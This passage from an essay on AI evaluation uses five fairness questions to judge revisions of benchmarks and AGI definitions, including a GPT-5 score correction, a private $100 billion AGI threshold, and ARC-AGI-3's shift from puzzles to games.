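4. Would the people making the revision accept the same reason if it had changed the verdict in the opposite direction?
5. Does somebody with no stake in the verdict check the change?

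The fourth question is the hardest because it is about a case that didn't happen, but one can look for indirect evidence. A critic who described a test's weakness before any machine passed it has a much better claim to fairness than one who noticed it just afterward.

Hendrycks and colleagues handled the correction of GPT-5's score well. Both versions are available, and anyone can check the arithmetic that explains the change. They were also right to apply the correction to GPT-5 rather than only to later models.

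The $100 billion threshold fails the first question because the public learned of it from a news report about private documents. It also fails the fifth, because the people who agreed to it stood to gain financially from it. The expert panel would have partly satisfied the fifth question, but the companies kept the definition secret throughout.

ARC-AGI-3 does well on the first three questions. The foundation explained why it was moving from puzzles to games, gave the games a new name and kept the earlier scores. It had evidence that training for the format had weakened the old test, and that reason doesn't depend on which company passed. ARC-AGI-3 is weakest on the fifth question, because the foundation designs the tests, runs them and decides when to replace them. An outside group could correct this by auditing the private games before each release, while the foundation continued to design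 them.
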